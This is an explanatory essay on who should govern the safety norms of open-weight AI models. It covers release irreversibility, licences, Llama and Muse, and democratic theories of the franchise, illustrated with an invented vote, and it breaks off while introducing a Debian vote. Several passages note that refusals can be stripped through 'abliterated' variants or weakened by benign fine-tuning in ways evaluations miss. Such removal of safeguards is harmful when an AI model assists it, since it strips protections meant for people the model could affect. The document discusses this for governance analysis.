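# Who should set the safety norms of open-weight AI models

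## What is decided about an open-weight model's safety, and who decides it now?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Meta's Llama family is the best-known American example. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi come from Chinese companies, and OpenAI has released two models called gpt-oss. Most are large language models, which generate text by predicting what should come next. Programmers use them to build chatbots, coding tools and translation services. Most open-weight models also have safety norms, which are rules about what the model should refuse, what people may use it for, or when its makers may release it. These rules may be written in a document or built into the model. The developer, meaning the company or institute that trained the model, currently sets most of them, but has much less control over them once the model is released.

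### Weights, training and licences

A model's parameters, which engineers usually call weights, are numbers that together determine how it responds to whatever a person types. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released to the public in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. Graham and Xu's *Kimi's Tightrope* puts their total size at 1.56 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive, though running the model takes far more expensive machinery.

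Developers produce the weights in stages. In pre-training, they feed the model an enormous body of text and adjust the weights until it predicts that text well. The resulting base model has learned grammar and a wide range of facts but has had little training in following or refusing instructions. In post-training, developers show the model curated pairs of instructions and answers, reward the responses that human raters prefer, and train it to avoid harmful output. Most refusals that users see come from this stage. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and anyone who has the weights and some computing power can do it. Someone who fine-tunes, merges or compresses a model creates a derivative model, which they can also publish.

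A model's tendency to refuse some requests is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so anyone who can change the weights can change that tendency.

Unlike open-weight models, closed models such as Anthropic's Claude are available only through a company's service. The weights stay on machines that the company controls, so it can watch for abuse, filter requests and cut off customers. Fully open-source AI requires more than public weights. Jasser (2026), in *‘Open-Washing’ Is Everywhere in AI. Four Criteria Cut Through It*, reserves the term for models whose architecture, training code, weights and training data are all public, under licences that permit unrestricted use, modification and redistribution. Very few models qualify; his examples are OLMo, GPT-NeoX and K2. The lack of training data matters for safety norms because an outsider who has only the weights can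 change how a model behaves but cannot inspect or redo the choices made in pre-training.

A model's licence and hosting platform also affect how it reaches the public. The licence sets the legal terms on which people may use the model. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, both borrowed from software, allow nearly anything, while some developers write their own licences with use restrictions, clauses that forbid stated uses. The hosting platform is a site that stores and distributes models. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) identifies Hugging Face as the largest, with almost two million models, and cites earlier research in which 1% of the models there accounted for 99% of the downloads. A few developers' choices therefore reach most of the people who use open-weight models.

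### Why a release cannot be undone

When a company finds a fault in a closed model, it repairs the copy on its own servers, and every user has the repaired version at once. After an open release, the developer can't repair everyone's copy. It can delete the files from its own page, but people who have already downloaded them keep their copies and can upload them elsewhere. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes this as having "no undo button". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes release as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. The framework was published jointly by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that has itself released open models, so the point is hard to dismiss as a rival's complaint.

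A developer that cannot recall a model also no longer knows who runs it or for what. It cannot trace a harmful use back to its source. It can publish a corrected version, but the correction works only where downstream users choose to install it. Users can also weaken the model's safety norms without bad intentions. Tse and colleagues point to research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data weakened a model's refusals, and Özcan and colleagues add that standard evaluations often miss the change.

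Although nobody can withdraw an open-weight release, its influence may fade. Linåker and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that developers on Hugging Face tend to gather around a new model and then leave for the next one. This is somewhat reassuring about careless users but less so about malicious ones, who may be content with an old model that meets their needs.

### The six decisions

Discussions of who should "govern" an open-weight model conflate at least six decisions. Different people make these decisions at different times, and some are much harder to reverse than others.

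| Decision | Who makes it today | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| What goes into the training data | The developer, within copyright and privacy law | Only in the next model |
| What the released model refuses | The developer, in post-training | Anyone with the weights can, in their own copy; the developer cannot in copies already downloaded |
| Whether the weights are released | The developer | Not after release |
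| What the licence forbids | The developer | For later versions; an Apache 2.0 grant is irrevocable |
| What hosting platforms carry | Each platform | Yes, but copies elsewhere remain |
| What deployers add or remove | Each deployer, the firm or person running the model inside a product | Yes, at any time, in that product |

Outsiders see least of the decisions about training data. Meta (2026) lists publicly shared Instagram and Facebook posts in its public summary of the data behind Muse Spark, a model it launched in April 2026. Meta chose to use those posts, and the people who wrote them can read about that choice in the summary. The summary is not especially helpful, scoring about 72 for transparency and 48 for usefulness in AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026), an outside evaluation of such summaries. Once the weights are released, a fine-tuner can add to what a model has learned, but reliably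 removing something is harder. Methods for erasing selected knowledge exist, but researchers have criticised them for damaging useful abilities and for being easy to get around.

Refusals are unusual because the developer sets the default and anyone downstream can then override it. When Meta released an open version of Muse Spark on 15 October 2026, it gave that version extra safety training to make it harder to misuse without guardrails, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model*. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reported that Hugging Face already carried thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" variants, whose refusals had been deliberately removed. The default still matters a lot, since most people who use a model never retrain it.

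The same three authors observe that developers alone judge whether to release a model, with no shared standard to guide them. One company may hold back a model as too dangerous while another publishes an equally capable one after minimal testing. The least cautious developer capable of building such a model therefore decides for everyone.

Licences are a weak way to enforce safety norms on individual users, because the licensor cannot see who runs a model on a private machine. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open models although the licence explicitly prohibited it. Licences work fairly well on large cloud companies, which are visible and have lawyers and revenue to protect. Graham and Xu make this point about Kimi K3, whose licence requires firms with more than $20 million in yearly revenue to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before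 reselling the model as a cloud service. They expect that clause to cover almost every reseller. But such companies are seldom the users whom a rule against weapons-making is meant to stop.

A platform can remove or restore a model at any time, but only on its own site. People can download the weights of Muse Spark Open from Hugging Face and from Amazon, Google and Microsoft services, so if one of the four removes the model, people can still get it from the other three.

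Deployers make the final decisions about what an end user sees, and outsiders can find it hard to tell those decisions from the developer's. The Kimi app refused to answer when Jasser asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protest. He notes that he tested the app, not the weights, and that a filter in the app can differ from the model underneath. In this case Moonshot was responsible for both, but the same uncertainty arises when a bank or school adds its own filter to another developer's model. A person who objects to what such a product refuses may not know whom to complain to.

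### Who takes part, and when

Linåker and colleagues offer some of the best evidence on who takes part when developers make these choices. They interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia, typically for 30 to 60 minutes each. To find projects, they searched Hugging Face's catalogue for base models that other people had adapted more than 100 times, then narrowed the list to the 250 most downloaded. Community-driven projects were missing from that list, so the researchers added several they already knew of. One researcher coded each transcript by theme and a second reviewed the coding. The team stopped interviewing when further interviews produced no new themes.

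They sorted the projects into five organisational models. In a company-led project, such as Llama or Hugging Face's SmolLM, the firm's own staff and contractors make the decisions. A single research institute can also be in charge, as AI Singapore is for its SEA-LION models, though partners and donors then gain some soft power. Several institutes can also work together under a grant, as in OpenGPT-X, where the grant agreement assigned tasks to each of ten German organisations. The remaining two models are grassroots projects, one with a non-profit sponsor, like EleutherAI, and the other with a company sponsor, like the BigScience Workshop. Both draw on volunteers, but a core group or the sponsor controls the critical decisions.

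In all five cases, a company, an institute, a set of contracted partners or a small core group made the final decisions about the model. The multilingual Aya project probably came closest to an exception. More than 3,000 people contributed and could shape its direction, but the non-profit arm of the company Cohere still set the structure, pace and deadlines.

The finding that matters most for safety norms is that participation was narrow until release. Pre-training demands scarce expertise and very large computing resources, and some firms treat their methods as trade secrets. Post-training was hardly more open. Interviewees described sharing datasets and showing unfinished versions to trusted partners, as Hugging Face did with some startups, but most of the work stayed inside the organisation. After release, participation spread quickly into fine-tuning, testing, feedback and new applications.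 This fits awkwardly with the six decisions, because developers choose the training data and the refusals before release, and outsiders who join later can change only their own copies.

Some projects did involve outsiders earlier. Volunteers with SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation, contributed more than 60,000 responses to surveys assessing toxic language, and such judgments bear directly on what a model should produce. SpeakLeash's founders still made the critical decisions about training its Bielik models.

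The study has several limits. Its interviews were about collaboration in general, not safety rules in particular. All the interviewees were developers, so none represented end users or affected outsiders, meaning people a model may harm or help even though they don't build, deploy or use it. One author works at Hugging Face, which built one of the projects and coordinated another. The study also deliberately selected projects with open collaboration. This probably strengthens the central finding, because if even these projects kept outsiders away from post-training, the ordinary open-weight developer is unlikely to be more welcoming.

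### Llama, a company-led case

Meta wrote both documents that set the terms for Llama. The *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) sets the conditions for using, reproducing, distributing and modifying the models, and a separate acceptable-use policy lists the prohibited uses. Under both the *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* and the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), anyone who accesses or uses the model agrees to the policy. Both policies refer readers to Meta's website for the latest copy, which suggests that Meta expects to revise them and sees no need to consult anyone first. People who are unsure whether the licence or the policy permits their planned use also turn to Meta, whose *Troubleshooting & FAQ* has an entry for researchers, government agencies and others in that position.

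On paper, these terms bind many people, including the engineer who fine-tunes Llama and the company that deploys it. Read literally, they also bind a shopper who has never heard of the policy but uses a customer-service chat that runs on Llama. Developers of derivative models must include "Llama" in their model's name, and users above certain thresholds need a special licence. But an outsider defrauded by someone using Llama is not a party to the agreement that the fraudster broke.

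Outsiders could ask the company for changes. Users send requests through the project's channels, and the company may then "choose to consider and respond to" them, according to Linåker and colleagues. A few outsiders had closer access. AI Singapore, for instance, worked with both the Llama team and Google's. Most importantly, outsiders could alter their own copies. An interviewee from Meta put downloads of Llama models and their derivatives at 650 million, and the number of fine-tuned versions that people had re-uploaded at about 60,000.

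Outsiders could not change the policy, the licence or the list of people eligible for it. An interviewee at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, reported that he could not apply for a Llama licence because his identity placed him in mainland China. Outsiders also could not decide whether Meta would release another open model. When Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, it kept the weights to itself. *Life After Llama* reports that this raised concerns among developers who had built projects on Llama. They had no vote on the decision, but their existing copies of Llama kept working. A release cannot be undone, which makes a dangerous one so serious but also protects people who rely on a model if its maker changes its mind.

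The best case for leaving these decisions with a company like Meta is that it knows how it trained the model, can afford to test it for dangerous abilities, and is a single identifiable party to blame if the tests were poor. But people can't blame a company for poor tests unless somebody can see them. Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that Meta had released its most advanced open models without any public assessment against its own safety framework, and that the framework did not commit the company to publishing one. Outsiders therefore could not check whether Meta had followed its own rules.

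### The licences of 2026

Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a smaller model that runs on a personal computer. *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (The Indian Express, 2026) reported that Meta used the existing Apache 2.0 licence instead of writing custom terms, as it had for Llama. Apache 2.0 has no list of forbidden uses. Meta said it had evaluated Glimmer against its safety framework for open-weight models before release, so its safety norms for this model rest on that evaluation and on trained behaviour that a user can retrain.

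Muse Spark Open followed two months later, with 816 billion parameters to Glimmer's 30 billion and another custom licence. This time, a commercial condition drew attention. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, a business that, together with its affiliates, takes in more than $20 million over twelve months must notify Meta and sign a separate agreement before offering the model to others as a service. Moonshot had used the same figure for Kimi K3 in July, while DeepSeek distributes its models under permissive terms without a revenue ceiling. Such a clause protects the developer's income but does not directly address misuse. It might help indirectly, because large hosts must notify Meta and negotiate an agreement, in which Meta could ask for safety conditions.

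### Being consulted and having the right to decide

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a long essay alongside Muse Glimmer. Chan's (2026) *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* reports that he warned against leaving advanced AI in the hands of a few people, businesses or governments. According to Reporter.gr's *Πέντε πράγματα που πρέπει να γνωρίζετε για το μανιφέστο του Ζάγκερμπεγκ*, he also argued that users, not a model's maker, should determine its values, and announced that Meta's board would have the power to decide whether new models meet safety criteria that the board itself has approved. On that account, the board gains a decision right, meaning the recognised power to settle a given question. This is a real check on Zuckerberg, whose stated reason is that no one person should be solely responsible for such a choice, but it is internal to the company.

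If a developer can hear an objection and go ahead anyway, the objector was consulted but had no decision right. Yoshino and Lemos (2026) draw on their experience as members of the independent body that Meta set up in 2019 to oversee its social media platforms. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, they argue that proper oversight needs decisions that bind the company, and that where a body can only recommend, the company should have to answer in public. A duty to answer falls short of a decision right but is much stronger than consultation alone. Meta did not have even that duty for a request about Llama, which it was free to leave unanswered.

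Open weights complicate the distinction because they give people a good deal of power without any decision right. The Thai developers of Typhoon, who built some of their models on Llama 3, could strengthen its refusals or remove them, and Meta had no technical means of stopping them. But they could not change the refusals in the copy that the next person downloaded from Meta.

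## On what grounds does anyone deserve a say?

Meta could ignore a request about Llama's rules because nobody outside the company had a decision right over them. People who think outsiders should have one give different reasons. A person might deserve a say because she helped build a model, uses it, could be harmed or helped by it, has to obey its rules, or understands the technology. Each reason supports a different franchise, meaning who can vote on a decision and how much each vote counts.

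### An invented vote

In an invented example, an open-weight project is deciding whether to remove its model's ability to imitate named people, for instance by writing messages that sound like a particular politician or schoolteacher. The project has 200 contributors, who supply code, data, testing or other work, and 40% of them favour removal. It has 40,000 users, and 30% of them favour removal. The model could imitate 1,000,000 people who neither build nor use it, and 90% of them favour removal. To keep the arithmetic simple, everybody votes and nobody belongs to two groups.

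Removal therefore has the support of 80 contributors, 12,000 users and 900,000 outsiders. Whether it passes depends on how the project counts them.

| Voting rule | Support for removal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors only | 80 of 200 (40%) | Loses |
| Users only | 12,000 of 40,000 (30%) | Loses |
| Everyone, one vote each | 912,080 of 1,040,200 (about 88%) | Passes |
| Average of the three groups' percentages | (40 + 30 + 90) ÷ 3 = about 53% | Passes |
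| At least two of the three groups must agree | One group of three | Loses |

Averaging the percentages gives one contributor the same weight as 200 users or 5,000 outsiders, so it is less of a compromise than it looks. Requiring two groups to agree lets 120 contributors and 28,000 users block something that 900,000 outsiders want. Everyone's opinions are the same in every row, so anyone who already knows what each group thinks can pick the rule that produces the result they want.

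### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Supporters of almost any of these rules could call it democratic. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) found that AI companies use the word for four goals. Democratising use means making AI easier for many people to use, as when Stability AI promoted its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a tool for billions. Democratising development means helping more people to build and adapt models, for example by sharing weights or paying for computing time. Democratising profits means spreading the money that AI earns. A proposed "Windfall Clause", for example, would bind a company to give away part of its profits if they exceeded a threshold such as 1% of the world's economic output. Democratising governance means spreading influence over whether, how and by whom AI should be used, developed and shared.

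These goals can conflict. In the invented project, keeping the model's ability to imitate people makes it useful to more users, and publishing retraining tools helps more people develop it. The project could also share its revenue with the people the model imitates. None of these steps gives those people any power over whether the model imitates them.

Seger and colleagues argue that governance takes precedence over wider use, development or profit-sharing, because those are only worth having when they fit the interests and values of the people they affect. If those people prefer a restriction, the democratic choice is to restrict. Seger and colleagues suggest that anyone who only means "available to everyone" should say "broad accessibility" rather than "democratisation". They also notice a gap in a popular argument for open release. Emad Mostaque, as Stability AI's chief executive, defended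 the company's choice to release its models by objecting to leaving such powerful technology with "a centralised, unelected entity", but he did not address who should make such a choice.

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, later proposed "Democracy Levels", a set of milestones for judging how far an organisation has moved towards democratic governance. Such a scale is useful once people agree on who belongs in the process. Seger and colleagues' case for putting governance first assumes that being affected earns a person influence, but there are serious competing views about what does.

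### Having done the work

Contributors have an obvious claim, since there would be no model without them. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* that creators and other contributors already in effect decide which values go into open models. But having this power doesn't show that they deserve it.

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey give contributors better support. They criticise ordinary companies as undemocratic and argue that workers are more motivated when they feel they are working for themselves. On this view, contributors should have a lot of power over who does which tasks and how the project runs, because those decisions affect them most. But the invented vote is mainly about strangers, and building a model doesn't give contributors the right to set its safety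 norms, just as building a road doesn't give people the right to set its speed limit.

If work does earn a vote, it is also hard to justify limiting votes to the 200 contributors. A model may imitate a novelist well because its developers trained it on her books. Seger and colleagues point out that generative AI draws its value from training data that people produced over centuries. They discuss how to pay creators for that data, but the same reasoning could extend to votes. If the project accepted 60 such writers as contributors and 54 of them favoured removal, support among contributors would rise from 40% to about 52%, and removal would pass.

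### Using the model

Users would lose something if the project removed the ability, since some might use it to write parodies or design games with historical characters. Users also find faults that developers never imagined, which Seger and colleagues list as a common reason for releasing AI tools widely. That is a good reason to ask users what they have found, but a project can ask them without giving them votes.

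Users may also need votes less than other people do. Brighouse and Fleurbaey describe two forms of power: "voice", formally expressing an opinion in a decision, and "exit", the freedom to leave. They think exit can be a good alternative to voice in large, anonymous groups, as long as the decision doesn't have to reflect people's interests in a complicated way. Exit is unusually easy for someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, because she can keep running the old version, so she loses less from an unwelcome vote than a customer of a closed service would. An end user whose school or bank runs the model doesn't have that choice, because the school or bank decides which version to install.

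The more a user stands to lose from a decision, the stronger her claim to a say in it. Using a model gives her a claim because it is one way of being affected, and people the model could imitate are affected too.

### Being affected

According to the all-affected principle, everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, Warren traces the idea to a maxim in Roman private law, "what touches all must be approved by all". Much of the modern debate responds to *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, a 2007 article by the political philosopher Robert Goodin.

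Goodin's best-known argument is against giving votes only to the people a decision actually affects, since who they are depends on what the voters decide. The invented project would need the result of its vote before it could list the voters. If it votes to keep the imitation ability, nothing changes, so arguably the decision affects nobody. If it votes to remove the ability, users lose a feature and outsiders gain some protection.

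To avoid this incoherence, Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, includes everyone who will probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. The agenda matters because a project that can vote on imitation can also vote on whether its model should help with hacking, so even people whom it could never imitate have an interest in what it might decide. Goodin accepts that, ideally, everyone in the world would therefore have a vote on everything. He admits that such a democracy may be politically impossible and, given how little people sympathise with distant strangers, perhaps even undesirable for now.

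Goodin responds to the worry that this would admit many people with no interest in a decision by arguing that they would vote at random and so make no difference to the outcome. That is roughly right on average, but random votes still add noise. Suppose 1,000,000 indifferent people joined the contributors' vote. Their yes and no votes would typically differ by several hundred, while the contributors' own margin is only 40, so the result would be close to a coin toss. Goodin also concedes that this is a concern if unaffected people don't vote at random, and on a question about politicians they might well vote along party lines.

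Some philosophers think he gave up on the narrower principle too early. *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) defends the "actually affected" version against the charge of incoherence. Both versions have trouble with simple cases, such as this one from ANU's *Thesis Proposal Review*. Sherlock bets Mycroft £500 that Mary will accept John's offer of marriage. Her answer will affect Sherlock, but he surely has no right to influence it. Likewise, a fraudster who makes his living impersonating people online would lose a great deal if the project removed imitation, but few people would give him a vote on that basis. The principle therefore has to cover only interests that deserve protection, and somebody has to judge before the vote which ones do.

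*Defining the demos* (2012) rejects the whole approach. It argues that democratic procedures are about people acting together, and that we should ask what a group may permissibly do before asking who should help decide it. For the invented project, we would first ask whether it may help strangers imitate a schoolteacher without her consent. If it may not, no electorate could make that help acceptable. Brighouse and Fleurbaey similarly think an individual should control matters in which only she has a stake, such as her thoughts and movements. If the project could block imitation person by person, each person could decide for herself, and there might be nothing left to vote on. This works well for the schoolteacher but less well for a president, since the public has some interest in being able to mock its rulers.

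### Being bound by the rule

The all-subjected principle gives a say only to people who are subject to a decision. The best argument for it is that someone who faces a penalty for breaking a rule has a special claim to help make it. It can give very different results from the all-affected principle. In an example from Goodin's 2007 article, recorded in a reader's 2021 notes, a government quota on fishing binds only domestic fishermen but affects foreign ones too.

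*Democratically Binding* also helps to show whom a model's rules bind. On Goodin's account, a law binds a person when it applies to her and constrains what she does, usually through both penalties and moral force. If the project banned imitation in its licence, the ban would bind users in much the same way. If it changed the weights instead, it would command nobody, and users would find that the new version imitated people badly. Neither approach would bind the people the model could imitate. In a vote among contributors and users, 12,080 of 40,200 people (30%) would favour removal, so it would lose. The people a safety norm protects often have nothing to obey, which is a serious objection to relying on the all-subjected principle alone.

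The all-subjected principle doesn't reliably keep the electorate small, because anyone who might download the model could one day fall under its licence. *Who Should Decide?* describes the all-affected and all-subjected principles as the leading views among philosophers, and reports that both would radically widen the franchise.

### Knowing more than other people

John Stuart Mill proposed giving educated people extra votes because he thought they understood public questions better and judged them more impartially. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject this. Experts can judge whether a measure will achieve its purpose, but they do not necessarily understand other people's interests better or care more about them. An engineer in the invented project may know that removing imitation would damage the model's ability to write dialogue, but she has no special insight into how much a teacher would suffer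 if someone forged messages in the teacher's name. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept experts having more influence if they earn it by persuading voters with good reasons. They make an exception where everyone wants the same thing and people differ only in what they know. For example, the project might reasonably let its best engineers choose the test for whether removal has worked.

Others define expertise much more broadly. In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) want AI governance to draw on seven kinds of knowledge, held by engineers, academics, elected representatives, civil society groups, industry, affected communities and international partners. They consider public comment enough for low-risk applications, but for high-risk ones they would give these groups binding power, including vetoes.

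Treating the experience of harm as expertise helps include affected people in the decision, but it confuses what they know with what they stand to lose. Vetoes also favour the status quo. The model in the example can already imitate people, so users could veto removing that ability, while a veto would not help the outsiders who want it removed. If the project were instead voting on whether to add the ability, the outsiders could block it.

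### Who votes on who votes?

If a project held a vote to choose among these grounds, it would first have to decide who could vote. Philosophers usually call this the boundary problem. Arrhenius notes that it has other names, including Robert Dahl's "problem of the unit" and Goodin's problem of "constituting the demos" (the people who rule together in a democracy). He adds that very little had been written about it before Dahl and Frederick Whelan took it up in the 1980s.

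Voting doesn't help decide who deserves a say, as the invented project shows. Suppose everyone supports whichever franchise is likely to give them the result they want on imitation. Whichever group votes on the franchise will then end up with the vote on imitation. If the 200 contributors choose the franchise, 120 will vote to keep outsiders out. If contributors and users choose together, 28,120 of 40,200 will do the same. If everyone chooses, 912,080 of 1,040,200 will vote to let outsiders in.

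One response is to accept existing groups as they are. Goodin calls this the communitarian view and thinks it has absurd consequences. If democratic principles don't limit how a group draws its boundaries, then denying the vote to women, the working classes or African Americans didn't violate those principles. The view is more plausible for a software project than for a state, because contributors choose to join, and those who dislike how the project is run can copy it and develop their own version. But the people whom the model imitates never joined and cannot leave.

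A project could instead use a principle to decide who gets a say. Someone still has to apply that principle, and at first this will probably be whoever controls the project. Their choice can't be fully democratic, but they can at least give reasons that the people they leave out could examine and dispute.

### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose one rule for both who votes and how much each vote counts: "Power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes". Someone with nothing at stake gets no power, and someone with twice as much at stake as her neighbour gets twice the power. They measure stakes by how far a decision affects a person's flourishing, so having strong feelings or a financial interest is not enough.

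Brighouse and Fleurbaey give three reasons for giving more say to people with more at stake. When stakes are very unequal, equal votes show little respect to people who would have to live with decisions made by those who are barely affected. People also have more control over their own lives when they have more power over the things that matter most to them. Finally, unequal weights can produce better decisions, a claim they support with a short theorem.

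Let I(x) be how well option x serves a person's interests, and let f be a function that gives a gain more weight the worse off the person who gets it is. If f is the square root, for example, a fall from 16 to 9 counts as much as a fall from 100 to 81, because each lowers the square root by 1. A loss of 7 to the worse-off person therefore matters as much as a loss of 19 to the better-off one. In a choice between options x and y, the theorem gives each person a voting weight equal to the size of the difference between f(I(x)) and f(I(y)). If everyone votes for the option that better serves their interests, the winner is the option with the higher total of f(I) across the population.

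In the proof, each person's voting weight is the size of her gain or loss, so an option wins when its supporters gain more in total than its opponents lose. This also rules out a paradox of majority voting, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Weighted votes rank options by their total benefit, and such a ranking can't contain a cycle.

The theorem assumes the correct weights are known. In practice someone has to estimate them, and a small change in the estimates can reverse the result.

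### How the estimate decides the vote

Suppose that the invented project weights votes by stake. A contributor's vote counts as 1 and a user's as 2, because users would lose a feature they rely on. An outsider's vote counts as s, which is her stake relative to a contributor's. The two sides then have these totals:

- For removal: (80 × 1) + (12,000 × 2) + (900,000 × s) = 24,080 + 900,000s
- Against removal: (120 × 1) + (28,000 × 2) + (100,000 × s) = 56,120 + 100,000s

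Removal passes if 24,080 + 900,000s is greater than 56,120 + 100,000s, or 800,000s is greater than 32,040, so s must be greater than about 0.04. The outsiders win if each has more than about one twenty-fifth of a contributor's stake, or one fiftieth of a user's.

The threshold depends mainly on how an outsider's stake compares with a user's. The contributors' own weight hardly affects it, because they are few and fairly evenly divided. Even if each of their votes counted as 100, the threshold would rise only to 0.045.

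Suppose imitation would seriously harm one outsider in 100 and leave the rest unharmed, and nobody can tell in advance who the victims will be. The average outsider's stake is then one hundredth of a victim's, so it exceeds 0.04, and removal passes, if the harm to a victim counts for more than 4, or twice what each user would lose. Most people would probably say that a teacher losing her job over forged messages is more than twice as bad as a user losing a parody tool. But if imitation harms only one outsider in 10,000, the harm to each victim must count for more than 400, and the answer is much less obvious.

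The estimate of stakes can settle the result before anyone votes. If s is below about 0.032, removal fails even if every outsider votes for it, assuming contributors and users vote as before. If s is above about 0.1, removal passes with the support of 90% of outsiders, even if every contributor and user opposes it. These thresholds differ by a factor of about three, while the difference between one victim in 100 and one in 10,000 changes s by a factor of 100.

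Stakes also depend on what else is available. If people can easily get the same ability from another model, removing it from this one protects outsiders less. Seger and colleagues describe how Google Research withheld its code for an image-generation technique because malicious people might use it to mislead viewers. Within 11 days, one person had reproduced the technique for Stable Diffusion and released it openly. A substitute also reduces the stake of the invented project's users, since they can use it too. The result therefore changes only if one group's stake falls proportionally more than the other's.

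### Who should estimate the stakes?

The project's leaders could estimate each group's stake, but they know roughly how each group will vote and may care about the outcome. People who report their own stakes have a reason to exaggerate. Sahoo and Chhawacharia propose a score for the severity of AI incidents that weights the views of different stakeholders, and they acknowledge that their method may overlook strategic manipulation and differences in power. Researchers could estimate how often imitation harms people, but they can't measure how many parodies it is worth losing to protect a teacher's reputation. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that measuring stakes requires a theory of social justice, and people who disagree about justice will disagree about the weights. If the project puts the weights to a vote, it faces the boundary problem again, because it must first decide who can vote on them.

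These are strong objections, but defenders of proportionality have some good replies. The best is that nobody can avoid estimating stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that every election so far has used unequal weights, because people outside the electorate had a weight of zero. If the invented project lets only contributors and users vote, it sets s at zero. A head count of everyone sets all stakes equal. These are estimates too, though usually nobody has had to defend them.

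Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people need to vote even when their stakes are known, because stakes show how much a decision matters to someone but not which option she prefers. The 100,000 outsiders who oppose removal may have as much at stake as those who support it. Some opponents might be politicians who enjoy being parodied, which the project could learn only by asking. This is correct, but it is a weaker case for voting than it seems. Any opinion poll would give the project a rough idea of each group's views, and weighting those views by stakes could then largely determine the decision.

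Other critics worry that unequal votes create a hierarchy. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* quotes the philosopher Niko Kolodny's view that "if a procedure gives anyone a say, it should give everyone an equal say", but argues that people can still relate as equals when their votes are weighted by their stakes. One reason to agree is that the weights change with the issue. A contributor with little weight on imitation could have far more than any outsider on how the project organises its work. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, also consider giving everyone an equal budget of voting power to spread over many decisions. Nobody would then have more power overall, but someone badly affected by many decisions would have to spread the same budget more thinly.

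Defenders can also say that the estimate needn't be precise, because the invented project only needs to know whether s is above 0.04. It could ask researchers with no interest in the result to estimate how often imitation causes harm and how serious the harm is. People from all three groups, including some who can speak for the outsiders, could then judge how that harm compares with what users would lose. The project should publish both judgements as ranges before it asks anyone how they would vote. If the whole range for s lies on one side of 0.04, people can disagree about the details and still accept the same result. If the range runs from 0.01 to 0.2, the vote can't settle the question, because the result depends on which number in that range is used, and whoever picks the number makes the decision.

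## What happens when contributors decide?

Some volunteer software projects, such as Apache and Debian, have governed themselves for decades without estimating anyone's stakes. They let people who have done some of the work vote on decisions, and everyone else can choose whether to use the result. Open-weight model projects have adopted much of the same language, but they give contributors much less of a vote.

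### Earning a vote at Apache

The Apache Software Foundation is a charity that houses many free software projects, each run by its own Project Management Committee. A newcomer starts by sending in improvements. If the committee thinks her work shows merit, it invites her to become a "committer", who can change the project's files directly. Committee members rank above committers and cast the binding votes. Projects encourage everyone else to vote too, but only as advice.

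At the Apache Software Foundation, all binding votes carry equal weight. Under its principles, merit belongs to the individual rather than her employer, never expires, and doesn't transfer to another project. In *Success at Apache*, McGrail defends this system, calling Apache "an elitist organization that does not support an innate right to vote".

The power of a binding vote depends on what is being decided. Procedural matters need a simple majority. A change to the code normally needs three votes in favour and none against, so a single "no" is a veto, and only the person who cast it can withdraw it. To stop members from blocking changes capriciously, Apache counts a veto only if it comes with a technical justification, for example that the change opens a security hole or slows the program down. For minor changes a project can use "lazy consensus", in which someone announces what she plans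 to do and goes ahead if nobody objects within, say, three days.

Nobody can veto an Apache release. It needs at least three votes in favour and more for than against, so if nine committee members want to publish a new version and two think it is unsafe, the nine can publish it. Apache expects a project to call off the vote if somebody finds a serious problem, but the release manager, who is responsible for publishing that version, usually makes the final decision.

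Apache's rules let one member veto a code change but not a release. This is sensible for ordinary software, because a project can follow a bad release with a better one, and a veto on releases would let one stubborn member hold up everybody's work indefinitely. The same rules would be the wrong way round for open-weight models, because one worried member could block a change to an unreleased model, which the team can easily undo, but not the release, which it can't.

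Requiring technical reasons would also cause trouble. In the hypothetical project voting on whether to remove its model's ability to imitate people, a contributor could veto the removal because it would make the model worse at writing dialogue. If the project were instead voting on whether to add the ability, a contributor's objection that it would hurt schoolteachers might not count as technical enough.

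### How Debian's members vote

Debian is a free operating system that volunteers assemble from thousands of programs. It gives every member, or "developer", an equal vote on project-wide decisions. Under Debian's constitution, any developer can propose a general resolution, a formal decision by the membership, if enough others sponsor it (five at the latest count). Discussion then lasts at least two weeks, according to wRAR (2025), a Debian developer. Developers who dislike the proposal can draft rival options with their own sponsors, and proposers can amend their texts during the discussion. Finally, the developers rank the options, which always include "none of the above".

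In August 2026 Debian held a ranked vote on whether people could use large language models when contributing to the project. The ballot had eight options. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) gives the full count, so the vote is a good example of how the ranking works.

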